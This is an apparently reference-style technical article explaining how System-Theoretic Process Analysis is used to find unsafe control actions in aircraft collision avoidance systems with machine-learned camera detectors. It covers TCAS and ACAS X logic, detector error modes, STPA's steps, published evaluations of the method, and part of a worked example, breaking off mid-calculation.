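# Using STPA to find unsafe control actions in aircraft collision avoidance with learned perception

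## Aircraft collision avoidance and the learned detector

An airborne collision avoidance system detects nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks imminent, issues an instruction to climb, descend, turn or hold. The systems that airliners have carried since the 1990s find other aircraft through their transponders, which are radios that reply to an interrogation with identity and altitude. Some newer designs, mostly for drones, instead use a machine-learned model to detect aircraft in camera images. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one way to look for the dangers in such a design. The analyst models the system as controllers, commands and feedback, then asks when each command would be unsafe. To answer, the analyst needs to know what the commands are and how the information behind them can be wrong.

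### The last layer

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers of protection against mid-air collision. The first is airspace design and flight planning, which assign eastbound aircraft to odd altitudes and westbound aircraft to even ones, for instance. In the second, controllers give instructions to keep aircraft apart, or, near an airport without a control tower, pilots keep themselves apart by looking out of the window. The third is collision avoidance, which handles conflicts that the first two layers miss, mostly in the last minute before the aircraft would collide. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a training manual from the European air traffic organisation, describes the same three layers.

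Pilots originally relied on their eyes to avoid collisions, and cameras share some of the same weaknesses. A pilot may see the other aircraft too late or misjudge its position and motion, and the other aircraft may turn the wrong way. After two collisions over California, at San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, the United States required large aircraft to carry an independent system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS is partly credited with the later fall in mid-air collisions. Its successor, ACAS X, is a family of systems that includes ACAS Xa for large aircraft. A European Union regulation (2025) requires TCAS or ACAS Xa on turbine aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers, but it excludes uncrewed aircraft.

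### One encounter around the loop

Two airliners are flying straight at each other at the same altitude, above 20,000 ft. We follow the system on one aircraft, called the ownship, and call the other the intruder. About once a second, the ownship's TCAS interrogates the intruder's transponder. It calculates range from the time the reply takes, reads the intruder's altitude from the reply in steps of 25 or 100 ft, and gets a rough bearing from a directional antenna. A tracker smooths successive reports into a track, a running estimate of range, closing speed, relative altitude and vertical rate.

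The track goes to the avoidance logic, which turns an estimate of the intruder's state into an advisory. TCAS decides when to issue an advisory based on the time left until the closest approach, rather than on distance alone. In the simplest form, it calculates this time by dividing range by closing speed, and at this altitude the threshold for an advisory is 35 seconds. Two jets closing at 900 knots cover a quarter of a nautical mile each second, so the advisory comes when they are about nine nautical miles apart.

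Slow encounters break the simple ratio. An intruder that creeps up from behind at a few knots can be alarmingly near with minutes still on the clock. TCAS therefore computes

$$\frac{r - D^2/r}{v}$$

where $r$ is the range, $v$ the closing speed and $D$ a set distance, 1.1 nautical miles at this altitude. The expression reaches zero once the range has shrunk to $D$, however slow the approach. The intruder must also pass a similar test on altitude before the logic treats it as a threat.

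An advisory then appears on the pilot's display and sounds in the cockpit. The pilot changes the vertical rate, and the next round of replies produces a slightly different track. The logic runs again every second and can strengthen, weaken, reverse or cancel its previous advisory. Each advisory therefore changes the measurements used for the next one, so an error early in the encounter can affect later advisories.

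### How TCAS and ACAS X choose an advisory

To choose an advisory, TCAS first projects two paths for the ownship, a climb and a descent at 1,500 ft per minute, and normally picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance at the closest approach. It then projects several advisories in that direction and selects the mildest one that gives enough separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 ft and the chosen direction is down. The candidates range from limiting the current climb to descending at 2,500 ft per minute. TCAS selects a descent at 1,500 ft per minute because it is the mildest candidate that gives at least 400 ft.

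Every one of these projections includes a pilot who does nothing for five seconds and then accelerates the aircraft vertically at a quarter of g. For the two airliners above, the arithmetic shows how much hangs on that. From level flight, with 35 seconds to go, a pilot who responds on schedule has climbed about 710 ft by the closest approach. TCAS wants 600 ft at that altitude. Each further second of hesitation costs 25 ft, so a pilot who takes ten seconds instead of five ends up about 15 ft short. (The logic would probably have strengthened the advisory by then, and for a strengthened or reversed advisory it expects a reaction within two and a half seconds.)

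ACAS X replaces the rules with a table that its designers compute in advance. They describe an encounter by a handful of numbers. For vertical advisories these are the relative altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until the two lose horizontal separation. They give a collision a very large penalty, and give small penalties to issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it. A probabilistic model supplies the chance of each next state, allowing for random accelerations by the intruder and a variable delay by the pilot. Dynamic programming, a method that starts at the moment of collision and works backwards, then fills in the value of every advisory $a$ in every state $s$:

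$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $R$ is the reward, which is negative for a penalty, and $T$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. In flight, the computer looks up precomputed values in a table. Because the sensors leave the true state uncertain, the tracker provides a set of weighted possible states. The system averages the table's values over these states using the weights, then chooses the advisory with the best average. TCAS instead uses a single best estimate of the state and withholds its advisory when the track is too uncertain.

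In the optimised table, giving no advisory can be the intended output. When neither a climb nor a descent can still prevent the collision, the best entry is no advisory, because issuing one would add a penalty without changing the outcome. When the intruder is nearly level with the ownship and still some way off, the table also favours waiting until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. An analyst who counts every missing advisory as a fault will therefore classify some intended behaviour as faulty.

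In ACAS sXu, the variant for small drones, the autopilot rather than a pilot normally carries out the advisory. EUROCONTROL gives the expected time to start the manoeuvre as one second for the autopilot and five to ten seconds for a remote pilot responding to a first advisory.

### Why cameras

TCAS and ACAS Xa cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is missing or broken, and gliders and ultralights often fly without one. Pilots more or less cover this gap by looking out, but an uncrewed aircraft needs another way to detect such traffic. Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023) give this need as a main reason for vision-based systems in *AVOIDDS*, a public collection of simulated images for training and testing detectors. They say cameras replace the pilot's visual search and add a second source of detections where a radio-based one exists.

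Radar can also detect aircraft without a transponder, and ACAS Xu, the variant for larger drones, uses it. Small drones have trouble carrying the equipment. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera-only system for small drones, built at Carnegie Mellon University and flown against other drones. The payload, including six cameras and a computer, weighs about 1.6 kg.

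A camera has limited range. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that an intruder must cover at least 14 pixels to be tracked reliably. The smaller of their two test intruders, a six-rotor drone, reaches that size at 287 m, and the larger, a fixed-wing aircraft that takes off vertically, does so at 525 m. In their head-on flights, the closing speeds were 20 and 40 m per second respectively, which leaves 14.35 and 13.12 seconds until the aircraft meet. A five-second pilot delay would use up more than a third of that time in either case, which is a good reason to let the autopilot respond.

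### What the detector puts out, and how it errs

The learned detector is the trained model that finds other aircraft in the camera images. Its developers start with images in which each aircraft is labeled with a box drawn around it. Training adjusts the model's parameters (11.2 million in the AVOIDDS baseline) until the boxes it produces closely match the labels. Given a new image, the detector typically outputs a list of boxes, each with a confidence score. The designers pick a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. The score ranks the boxes, but it can't be assumed to be the probability that a box contains an aircraft unless someone has checked how often boxes with a given score contain one.

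Raising the threshold means fewer of the detector's boxes contain cloud or treetop, but it also makes the detector miss more aircraft. Engineers track these errors using recall, the share of aircraft that get a box, and precision, the share of boxes that contain an aircraft.

The ViSafe detector takes two successive greyscale frames and produces a map of likely aircraft centres. For each centre, it also outputs a box size, a fine correction, the shift since the previous frame, and an estimate of distance. A second, smaller model then classifies each cropped box and rejects any that it labels as something other than an aircraft. Tracking software links the remaining detections from frame to frame, and filters smooth the angles and range before the avoidance logic receives them.

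The most obvious error is a missed aircraft. The AVOIDDS baseline had a recall of 0.907, so it missed about one aircraft in eleven on its test images. An intruder that blends into a hillside in one frame will blend into it in the next, and possibly for the whole encounter, so misses in successive images are strongly correlated. If they were independent, a detector with this recall, running at ViSafe's rate of eight images a second, would miss an aircraft in all eight images from one second only about once in 200 million tries. In simulation, Kapoor and colleagues found that ViSafe let the aircraft come closer than the set safety distance in 10 per cent of encounters with the intruder above the horizon and in 91 per cent with it below. A miss also raises no alarm, because the detector's output is the same as for an empty sky.

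False detections are harmful because they trigger unnecessary manoeuvres, and an unnecessary turn can take the ownship towards traffic it would otherwise have passed. ViSafe reports that false positives often disrupted its avoidance logic, even with the second model in place, and that it relied on the tracking filters to limit them.

A detector can correctly detect an intruder and still get its position wrong. The intruder's direction follows from where the box sits in the image, but its range is much harder to estimate because a single camera does not measure it. At 14 pixels, one of the two ViSafe intruders is 287 m away and the other is 525 m away, so a model that mistakes one for the other will get the range wrong by nearly a factor of two. ViSafe reports that range was so much noisier than angle that the two were filtered separately to keep range errors from corrupting the angles. Range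 errors still affect the estimates of the intruder's speed and heading, because the system calculates these partly from changes in the estimated range.

Timing also causes errors. A tracker that waits for several consistent detections before accepting a track will suppress false tracks, but at 40 m per second, each second of waiting uses up 40 m of a 525 m margin. If the detector loses the intruder for a while and the next detection is too far from the old track, the software starts a new track and has to estimate the intruder's motion again. ViSafe's avoidance logic acts only while it has intruder information, so a dropout during a turn can make it stop avoiding the intruder before the turn is complete.

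### Why nobody has written down what it does

The standards body RTCA publishes a complete description of the TCAS logic, so an engineer can look up what TCAS should do at a given range, closing speed and altitude. EUROCONTROL concedes, however, that the logic's complexity makes its exact behaviour in real time difficult to predict. An engineer can also look up what ACAS X should do, because its table has a value for every advisory in each of a finite number of states.

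In one sense the detector is just as explicit, because its numbers are stored in a file and anyone can run it on an image to see which boxes it produces. But there is no statement, in terms of aircraft, weather and background, of which images will produce a box, and no full statement of which images should. An aircraft 14 pixels across against clear sky obviously should, but it is less obvious whether the detector should report an aircraft that covers three pixels, a wingtip at the edge of a cloud, or a paraglider. There are too many possible images to list. A ViSafe frame has 1,224 by 1,024 pixels, and with 256 shades of grey per pixel, the number of possible frames is about three million digits long.

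Developers train the detector on labelled images because they cannot write down a rule for recognising an aircraft. The images then serve as the specification, including any gaps in what they cover. The AVOIDDS images show three types of aircraft, a Cessna Skyhawk, a King Air and a Boeing 737, so they leave out the gliders and ultralights that make cameras attractive. A detector trained on these images may well find a glider, but nothing in the images or labels shows whether it will. Models tend to do worse when conditions differ from those in training, and Smyers and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee their images cover everything an aircraft will meet in service.

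Performance requirements fill part of the gap. The 14-pixel figure comes from a detect-and-avoid standard that requires the system to hold a track with 95 per cent probability. This requirement is testable, but it applies to a population of encounters and does not specify which encounters make up the other five per cent. ViSafe also derived the figure from a Bell 407 helicopter and scaled it by size to its drones, which is valid only if a 14-pixel drone is as easy to detect as a 14-pixel helicopter.

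Unlike its detector, ViSafe's avoidance logic has a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, the aircraft never come closer than a minimum distance. The logic maintains this distance while changing the planned flight as little as it can. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the proof assumes, among other things, that the perception feeding the logic is always accurate.

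## How STPA identifies unsafe control actions

If a learned detector gives the wrong position for an intruder, two aircraft can collide even though the cameras, the computer and the avoidance logic all work as built. Engineers at MIT developed STPA with accidents like this in mind, in which no component has failed. Two of them, Leveson and Thomas (2018), describe its four steps in a handbook for practising engineers.

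### Accidents without a broken part

One example is the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost even though its sensors behaved normally and its software met its requirements. The software had to cut the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors on the landing legs. Those sensors also give false signals when the legs unfold. This was expected, but nobody wrote it into the software requirements. During the descent, the software registered a false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

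STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A system stays safe as long as its controllers enforce constraints, such as keeping a lander's engines on until it is on the ground. An accident means some constraint was not enforced. A broken part can cause that, but so can a missing requirement or a late measurement.

The basic unit of the theory is a feedback loop in which a controller, either a person or software, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses each command using a control algorithm and a process model, which is its current representation of the process. The lander's algorithm correctly called for turning the engines off after landing, but its process model wrongly indicated that the lander was already on the ground.

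Older methods mostly start from failures. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with an accident and works down through the combinations of events that would produce it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst asks how each part could fail and what would follow. With either method, the analyst can assign each failure a probability and combine them, which works well for valves and relays that wear out more or less at random. Software does not wear out, and the lander's shutdown command had no failure rate to enter. An analyst can add "software cuts engines too early" to a fault tree, but only if they think of it.

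### Losses, hazards and the control structure

Leveson and Thomas use the wheel brakes of an airliner as an example. The Autobrake function applies the brakes automatically after a landing or an abandoned takeoff. The pilots arm it beforehand, and they can brake with the pedals or switch the brake computer off.

The analysis starts with the losses that stakeholders will not accept, such as death or injury. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in worst-case conditions. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, and a more specific version is that it slows down too little after landing. "Brake failure" is not a hazard because it is a possible cause of one. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, because although flight could end in a loss, aircraft are built to fly. The analyst then restates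 each hazard as a constraint. For the landing hazard, the aircraft must decelerate at some minimum rate within some number of seconds of touchdown. The handbook gives both numbers as "TBD", so the project's engineers must supply them.

The second step is to draw the control structure, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. The analyst can work out what feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. For example, autobrake has to engage on landing, so it needs a signal that the aircraft has landed, which switches that sense weight on the wheels can provide. Sometimes the drawing alone shows that a controller lacks the feedback it needs to carry out a responsibility.

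An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel exists. The recipient may not obey a command, and feedback may be wrong. Leveson and Thomas advise leaving out individual sensors until the fourth step to keep the diagram manageable. In a camera-based system, the learned detector may therefore appear at first only as an arrow labelled "intruder position".

### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

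In the third step, the analyst takes each command in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard.

| How the command could be unsafe | Wheel-brake example |
|---|---|
| Not given | Autobrake does not give the brake command during the landing roll, although the pilots have armed it |
| Given | Autobrake gives the brake command during a normal takeoff |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Autobrake gives the brake command more than a set number of seconds after touchdown |
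| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

The "given" row also covers commands of the wrong size or direction, such as braking too weakly or braking harder on one side than the other. The last row applies only to commands that have a duration. If the designers replace continuous braking with separate "start" and "stop" commands, an early stop becomes a timing error in the "stop" command.

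Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete. The claim is convincing because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command can only be wrong in its content, timing or duration. The analyst still has to decide which situations to consider, which is most of the difficulty.

A well-formed unsafe control action has five parts. In "Autobrake gives the brake command during a normal takeoff", the source is Autobrake, the type is "gives", the command is the brake command, and the context is a normal takeoff. The fifth part is a link to a hazard, in this case deceleration after the aircraft has passed the maximum speed at which the pilots can still abandon the takeoff. The context makes the command unsafe, because the same command is correct after landing. Engineers would leave a command out of the design if it were unsafe in every context.

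Beginners tend to get the context wrong in two ways. Some replace it with the outcome, as in "gives the brake command resulting in a collision", which leaves out when the command is dangerous. Others write down the controller's mistake, as in "gives the brake command when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". The context has to be the true state of the world, because a mistaken process model is a cause, which belongs in the fourth step. The TCAS example in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Tutorial* (Thomas, 2013), in which TCAS gives no advisory when a collision is imminent, follows this rule. With a camera-based system, "because the detector missed the intruder" would also belong in the fourth step.

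Each unsafe control action converts directly into a constraint on its controller. Autobrake must not give the brake command during a normal takeoff.

### Working back to the causes

The fourth step produces loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur. Suppose the aircraft has landed with Autobrake armed, but the brake computer sends no brake command. The computer may have failed, its algorithm may be flawed, or another controller may have sent it an unsafe input. Its process model may also be wrong, and Leveson and Thomas develop two scenarios in which it is.

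In one scenario, the process model wrongly shows the aircraft as stopped. This can happen because the brakes release and reapply rapidly to prevent a skid, and the measured wheel speed can briefly reach zero while the aircraft is still moving. In the other, the process model wrongly shows the aircraft as still in the air. This can happen when the wheels ride on a film of water on a wet runway and barely turn, when filtering delays the wheel-speed signal, when a crosswind landing produces conflicting signals about whether the aircraft is down, or when a sensor fails. Of these causes, an analyst looking for broken parts would be sure to find only the sensor failure.

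The analyst also looks for cases where the controller gives the right command but it has no effect. Hydraulic pressure may be too low, or an earlier command may have switched the brakes to a backup mode that bypasses the computer. On a wet runway, the brakes can grip the wheels while the tyres slide. The same water can also keep the computer from detecting the landing, and an analyst who listed "no touchdown signal" and "poor braking" as separate faults could easily miss the connection. For this reason, Leveson and Thomas want each scenario written as a connected story and warn against listing single factors, which they say amounts to an FMEA.

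### Context tables

Analysts originally found contexts by thinking hard and asking experts to review the result. Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013), introduced a systematic procedure. *An STPA Primer* (Leveson and Thomas, 2013) demonstrates it on subway train doors.

The analyst picks a controller and one of its commands, here "open doors". Next comes a list of the variables in the controller's process model that bear on the hazards, with the possible values of each. The values have to cover every possibility. "Open" and "closed" look complete for a door until someone remembers that it can be partly open. Every combination of values is a context, and for each one the analyst judges whether giving the command would lead to a hazard, at any time or only if it came too early or too late.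 A second pass covers withholding the command. For the train doors, the second pass gives this table:

| Train | Emergency | Position | Doorway | Is it hazardous not to open the doors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | No | At platform | Clear | No |
| Stopped | No | Away from platform | Clear | No |
| Stopped | No | At platform | Person in doorway | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Away from platform | Person in doorway | No (a crew member should help) |
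| Stopped | Yes | Any | Any | Yes |
| Moving | Any | Any | Any | No |

The number of contexts is the product of the numbers of values. With $k$ variables, where variable $i$ has $n_i$ values,

$$N = n_1 \times n_2 \times \dots \times n_k$$

Four variables with two values each give 16 contexts. The table has only six rows because the last one stands for eight contexts and the one above it for four. Splitting "moving" into "moving slowly" and "moving fast" would raise the total from 16 to 24, and adding a fifth two-valued variable instead would raise it to 32. The door controller has four commands (open, stop opening, close, stop closing), and the analyst must consider both giving and withholding each one. That makes 128 judgements over the 16 contexts, not counting questions about timing.

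There are far more combinations to consider at the level of individual sensors. The *Primer* lists twelve for the train, including three speed sensors and several for fire and smoke. Even with only two possible readings each, these give 4,096 combinations. Thomas therefore keeps the variables abstract for as long as possible. "Emergency" stands for anything that requires evacuation, such as fire, smoke or toxic gas. The analyst can also write rules, such as "opening the doors of a moving train is always hazardous", and let software fill in the rows. The software can flag any context that no rule covers or where two rules conflict.

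Some of the disagreements are real design problems. If a moving train catches fire, passengers may fall onto the track if the doors open, or be trapped with the fire if they stay shut. Changing the door controller can't resolve this. The *Primer* suggests giving passengers a way into the next car and braking the train immediately.

According to the *Primer*, the procedure finds every unsafe control action for the conditions considered. When the procedure's developers applied it to tables they had previously made by hand and had experts review, they invariably found missing entries, which is good evidence that it beats unaided review. It can still fail if the engineers leave out a condition that matters or misjudge a row. The *Primer* says misjudging a row is more likely. That may well be true for train doors, where a few variables describe the situation, but it is less plausible for a learned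 detector because nobody has a full list of the conditions that affect what it detects.

The tables also leave out mistaken process models. The variables describe what the controller needs to know, but each row treats their values as true. Pairing each of the 16 true contexts with each of the 16 that the controller's process model could contain would give 256 pairs, and the model would be wrong in 240 of them. STPA does not enumerate these pairs. The analyst looks for the important ones in the fourth step by working back from an unsafe control action, and may miss some.

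### What the method leaves to the analyst

STPA is a worst-case method. Autobrake's failure to brake stays on the list of unsafe control actions even though the pilots can brake by hand, because they might react too late and the designers would want to prevent the failure anyway. Analysts who remove an entry because a safeguard exists are assuming that the safeguard works.

STPA identifies unsafe control actions without estimating their probabilities. Leveson and Thomas say that engineers on real projects have often dismissed hazards as marginal or extremely unlikely when they could plausibly occur. They add that nobody can know the likelihood of a hazard before the design exists, or even afterwards if the system depends heavily on software. The disadvantage is that the resulting list does not separate common problems from rare ones. A missed aircraft gets the same entry whether the detector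 misses one in eleven, like the AVOIDDS baseline, or one in a billion. Anyone deciding whether the detector is good enough to fly has to get its miss rate elsewhere.

Much of the rest is expert judgement. The analyst chooses the variables, fills in the time limits and decides which contexts are hazardous. The search for causes depends most on experience. The *Primer* acknowledges that it offers much less help there than with the tables, and that some analysts stop before reaching this step. Checklists of typical causes exist, but the *Primer* warns that people tend to look only for what is on the list. It advises analysts to keep refining a cause until they find an effective way to deal with it.

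### The Lincoln Laboratory evaluation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre run by MIT, whether STPA could help it assess new air traffic concepts early in their design. In *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Method and Results to Support NextGen*, Harkleroad, Vela and Kuchar (2013) based their answer largely on a trial in which STPA specialists from another MIT group analysed interval management, a concept in which software calculates speeds that keep aircraft a set distance or time apart. The specialists identified 43 unsafe control actions in the version where air traffic controllers pass these speeds on to pilots. They also wrote nine high-level constraints, each of which would expand into 30 to 60 detailed requirements, for a total of 270 to 540.

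Harkleroad and colleagues found STPA's early steps, through the identification of unsafe control actions, systematic and apparently repeatable. They valued how the control structure directs attention to every component and information flow that might affect safety. The categories of unsafe control action overlapped. For example, an instruction that arrives after the conflict it was meant to prevent is both late and effectively missing. The overlap produced duplicate scenarios, which took extra time but left no gaps.

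Writing the requirements was much less orderly. One requirement set a precise accuracy for the positions that aircraft broadcast, and the reviewers could not tell where the figures came from or whether the concept needed them. Another came from the existing requirements for TCAS. The reviewers concluded that analysts with the same training would not always produce the same requirements, because the work drew on specialist knowledge that the control structure did not include.

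The analysis also missed some problems, such as the possibility that new speed advice on an air traffic controller's screen could cover up other information. The specialists had no scenario for this. They had a general requirement that the new system must not interfere with existing ones, but the reviewers doubted that it was specific enough. The report's broader finding is that STPA, like every other method of modelling risk, cannot by itself capture every safety issue. How much analysts find with it depends on their expertise, their resources and the quality of the information about the system. In this trial the analysts knew STPA very well, but they were not experts in air traffic control and had only occasional access to people who were.

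Harkleroad and colleagues recommended that the FAA use STPA in early development alongside its existing process, which requires probability estimates that STPA does not supply. Lincoln Laboratory disclosed in the report that it had a contract with the group whose work it was reviewing, so the report's praise deserves a little more caution than its criticism.

Leveson and Thomas write in the 2018 handbook that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. In their evaluation five years earlier, Harkleroad and colleagues could not establish that anyone had run a double-blind, side-by-side comparison. They pointed out that a team with access to an earlier analysis needs to add only one hazard to outperform it. Leveson and Thomas refer readers to workshop presentations for the comparisons and do not say whether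 any were blind. The lander example shows that STPA addresses a kind of accident that failure-based methods handle badly, but the claim that it always finds everything they find needs better evidence.

### A standard, and an audit against it

Harkleroad and colleagues also wanted standard ways of writing requirements, labelling results and training analysts. Twelve years later, SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle and aerospace industries, issued J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). The 42-page document defines STPA's terms, steps and expected deliverables. A government or company can cite it in a contract that requires STPA.

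*The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) explains that SAE J3307 covers what an analysis must contain, while a companion document, J3187, covers how to do it. For each part of the four steps, J3307 gives the objectives, the activities and the results that the team must document. It also covers the plan for the analysis and the role of the facilitator, an experienced practitioner who guides the team. Vernacchia chaired the task force, which drew on people from more than 47 companies and took five years. It used SAE's standard for FMEA as a template. In *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* (Vernacchia, 2025), Vernacchia recalls that this helped to answer a committee member who thought STPA should have only a recommended practice. The method is still changing, and Vernacchia's example of a recent improvement is a new version of the fourth step that Thomas introduced in 2024.

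A year after the standard came out, *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) described an audit that used it. The auditors examined a multi-year, government-funded STPA project on an information system where errors could have serious consequences. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the project was not producing what its sponsor expected. The auditors scored it on 70 items, from 0 ("not addressed") to 3 ("fully addressed"). Fifty-seven items scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2 and none scored 3. The other two did not apply.

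The team had used STPA's vocabulary without carrying out most of the activities the standard requires. Thomas and Young list the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal STPA training and an implementation plan as contributing factors. They say that without the standard, people might have concluded that STPA doesn't work.

The scores probably make the project look worse than it was. J3307 did not exist until March 2025, as Thomas and Young acknowledge, so the team could not have followed it from the start. Thomas also co-developed STPA and has a stake in whether the method or its users get the blame. The audit measured whether the team did the required work, not how many hazards it missed. It is still useful to know that capable engineers can spend years on what they call STPA and complete so little of it. Training and a facilitator would presumably have helped them. The specialists in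 the Lincoln Laboratory trial had plenty of experience with STPA but lacked full-time help from people who knew air traffic control.

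## A worked analysis of a camera-based system

This illustrative analysis is original to this reference. It applies STPA's four steps to the loop in the AVOIDDS simulator. A learned detector processes a camera image, the detector's output becomes an estimate of the intruder's state, and a vertical avoidance logic turns that estimate into an advisory. Smyers and colleagues do not describe a pilot, so the illustration adds one who follows the advisories.

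The closest published precedent is an analysis of TCAS II, the version of TCAS that tells pilots which way to manoeuvre. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, used an early form of STPA to find four unsafe control actions for TCAS and five for the pilot. Most of the actions below have a counterpart in that analysis, but the causes differ because TCAS receives the intruder's altitude by radio, while a camera-based system has to work it out from the image.

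### The system and the assumptions

The avoidance logic is VerticalCAS, which Julian and Kochenderfer published with *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) as an open-source stand-in for an early ACAS Xa. Researchers still use it as a test case, for example in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which is about certifying neural networks. VerticalCAS describes an encounter with the same five variables as the vertical logic of ACAS X, and once a second it outputs one of nine advisories. Eight restrict the pilot, from "do not climb" to a climb or descent at 2,500 ft per minute. The ninth, "clear of conflict", leaves the pilot free to fly as planned. VerticalCAS issues it both when there has been no threat and when a threat is over.

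In the AVOIDDS encounters, both aircraft fly straight at 60 to 70 m per second, roughly towards each other. Without an advisory, they would pass within 100 m horizontally and 30 m vertically. Every encounter would therefore end in a near mid-air collision, which the simulator counts when they are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same moment.

Once the detector finds an intruder, the simulator queries the intruder for its relative location, so the detector's box does little more than trigger this query. A glider without a transponder could not reply, so the illustration assumes that software calculates the intruder's location from the box. It also assumes that VerticalCAS outputs "clear of conflict" whenever it has no track, and that the pilot takes five seconds to respond, the same figure TCAS uses.

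The illustration leaves out air traffic control. This is a serious omission because the analysis then cannot reveal conflicts between a controller's instructions and the collision avoidance system's advisories. Katz and colleagues recount such a conflict in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, where one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory.

### Losses, hazards and control structure

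The losses are death or injury, in the air or on the ground, and the destruction of an aircraft. The two hazards that can lead to them are the ownship coming within near mid-air collision distance of another aircraft and the ownship coming too close to terrain or an obstacle. The system's constraints are the inverse of these hazards. The ownship must stay at least 500 ft horizontally or 100 ft vertically from every other aircraft, and it must keep a minimum height above the ground.

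These distances are small for defining a hazard, since two aircraft 101 ft apart would satisfy the constraint. An analyst working on a real aircraft would probably choose larger distances, but this example uses the smaller ones so that its arithmetic matches what the simulator counts.

An analyst could easily leave out the terrain hazard, since the system exists to keep aircraft away from each other. Leveson listed six hazards for TCAS, including a manoeuvre into the ground, but analysed only the near mid-air collision. This kept the example short and matched the scope of a fault tree that MITRE, a research organisation, had produced for the FAA, which had nearly 300 boxes for that hazard alone.

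The control structure has two controllers:

| Controller | Commands | What its process model contains | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance logic | One of nine advisories each second, to the pilot | Relative altitude, both vertical rates, time until loss of horizontal separation, previous advisory | Intruder state from the camera and detector; own vertical rate from instruments |
| Pilot | Pitch and thrust, to the aircraft | Whether a threat exists, which way to go, height above the ground | Advisory display, altimeter, view from the cockpit |

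The avoidance logic is above the pilot in the control structure because it directs the pilot's flying during an encounter, although the pilot can refuse. Leveson treats the pilot as the actuator for TCAS, the part that carries out its commands, and adds that an advisory may require more than the aircraft can do.

The table shows two gaps in the feedback, even before the search for unsafe commands begins. One is that VerticalCAS has no input for height above the ground, so it has no basis for withholding a descent advisory near terrain. Operational systems do have this protection. ACAS X adds penalties to discourage descents at low altitude, and TCAS, according to Leveson, gives no advisories below 500 ft above the ground.

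VerticalCAS also considers only one intruder at a time, so a climb away from one aircraft could lead towards another. Katz and colleagues explain that ACAS X handles this by scoring each advisory against every intruder separately and picking the advisory whose worst score is best.

### Seven unsafe control actions

The table gives five unsafe control actions for the avoidance logic and two for the pilot.

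| Controller | Unsafe control action | Type | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance logic | Gives no climb or descend advisory when an intruder is on a collision course and a manoeuvre could still prevent the collision | Not given | Near mid-air collision |
| Avoidance logic | Gives a climb advisory when the intruder is above and the climb would close the gap | Given | Near mid-air collision |
| Avoidance logic | Gives an advisory when no intruder is a threat and terrain or other traffic lies in the advised direction | Given | Either |
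| Avoidance logic | Gives the first advisory when too little time remains for the pilot to gain 100 ft of separation | Too late | Near mid-air collision |
| Avoidance logic | Gives "clear of conflict" during an avoidance manoeuvre when the intruder is still on a collision course | Stopped too soon | Near mid-air collision |
| Pilot | Starts the advised manoeuvre more than five seconds after the advisory when an intruder is on a collision course | Too late | Near mid-air collision |
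| Pilot | Descends, as advised, when terrain is close below | Given | Too close to terrain |

The phrase "could still prevent the collision" in the first entry excludes cases where an optimised logic issues no advisory because no manoeuvre would help. The entry for the false "clear of conflict" leaves out the track dropout that could make the logic cancel the climb, because STPA deals with causes in its fourth step.

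In VerticalCAS, giving no advisory and giving "clear of conflict" are the same output. The two entries are still worth separating, because in one the pilot never receives a warning, and in the other the pilot abandons a manoeuvre that was working. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) uses a climb or descent that ends too soon as its example of the second case. An advisory that continues after the intruder has passed needs no separate entry, because the third entry already covers advisories given when no intruder is a threat.

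The pilot's two entries conflict because one requires the pilot to follow an advisory immediately and the other requires checking the ground first, which takes time. An accurate detector eases this conflict because the pilot can trust most advisories. False detections make it worse, and a pilot who has had many false alarms will presumably take longer to respond to a real one.

### How late is too late

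Engineers need a number for "too late" before they can test for it. Suppose both aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude, each at 60 m per second, and the detector first finds the intruder at 1,000 m. They close at 120 m per second, so they meet in 8.3 seconds. The pilot's response takes five seconds, which leaves 3.3 seconds to climb. At 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft per second, the ownship gains about 83 ft, which is less than the 100 ft it needs.

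This calculation is generous to the system. It assumes that the aircraft reaches its full climb rate at once. With a steady vertical acceleration $a$, the height gained is

$$\Delta h = w\left(\frac{R}{v} - t\right) - \frac{w^2}{2a}$$

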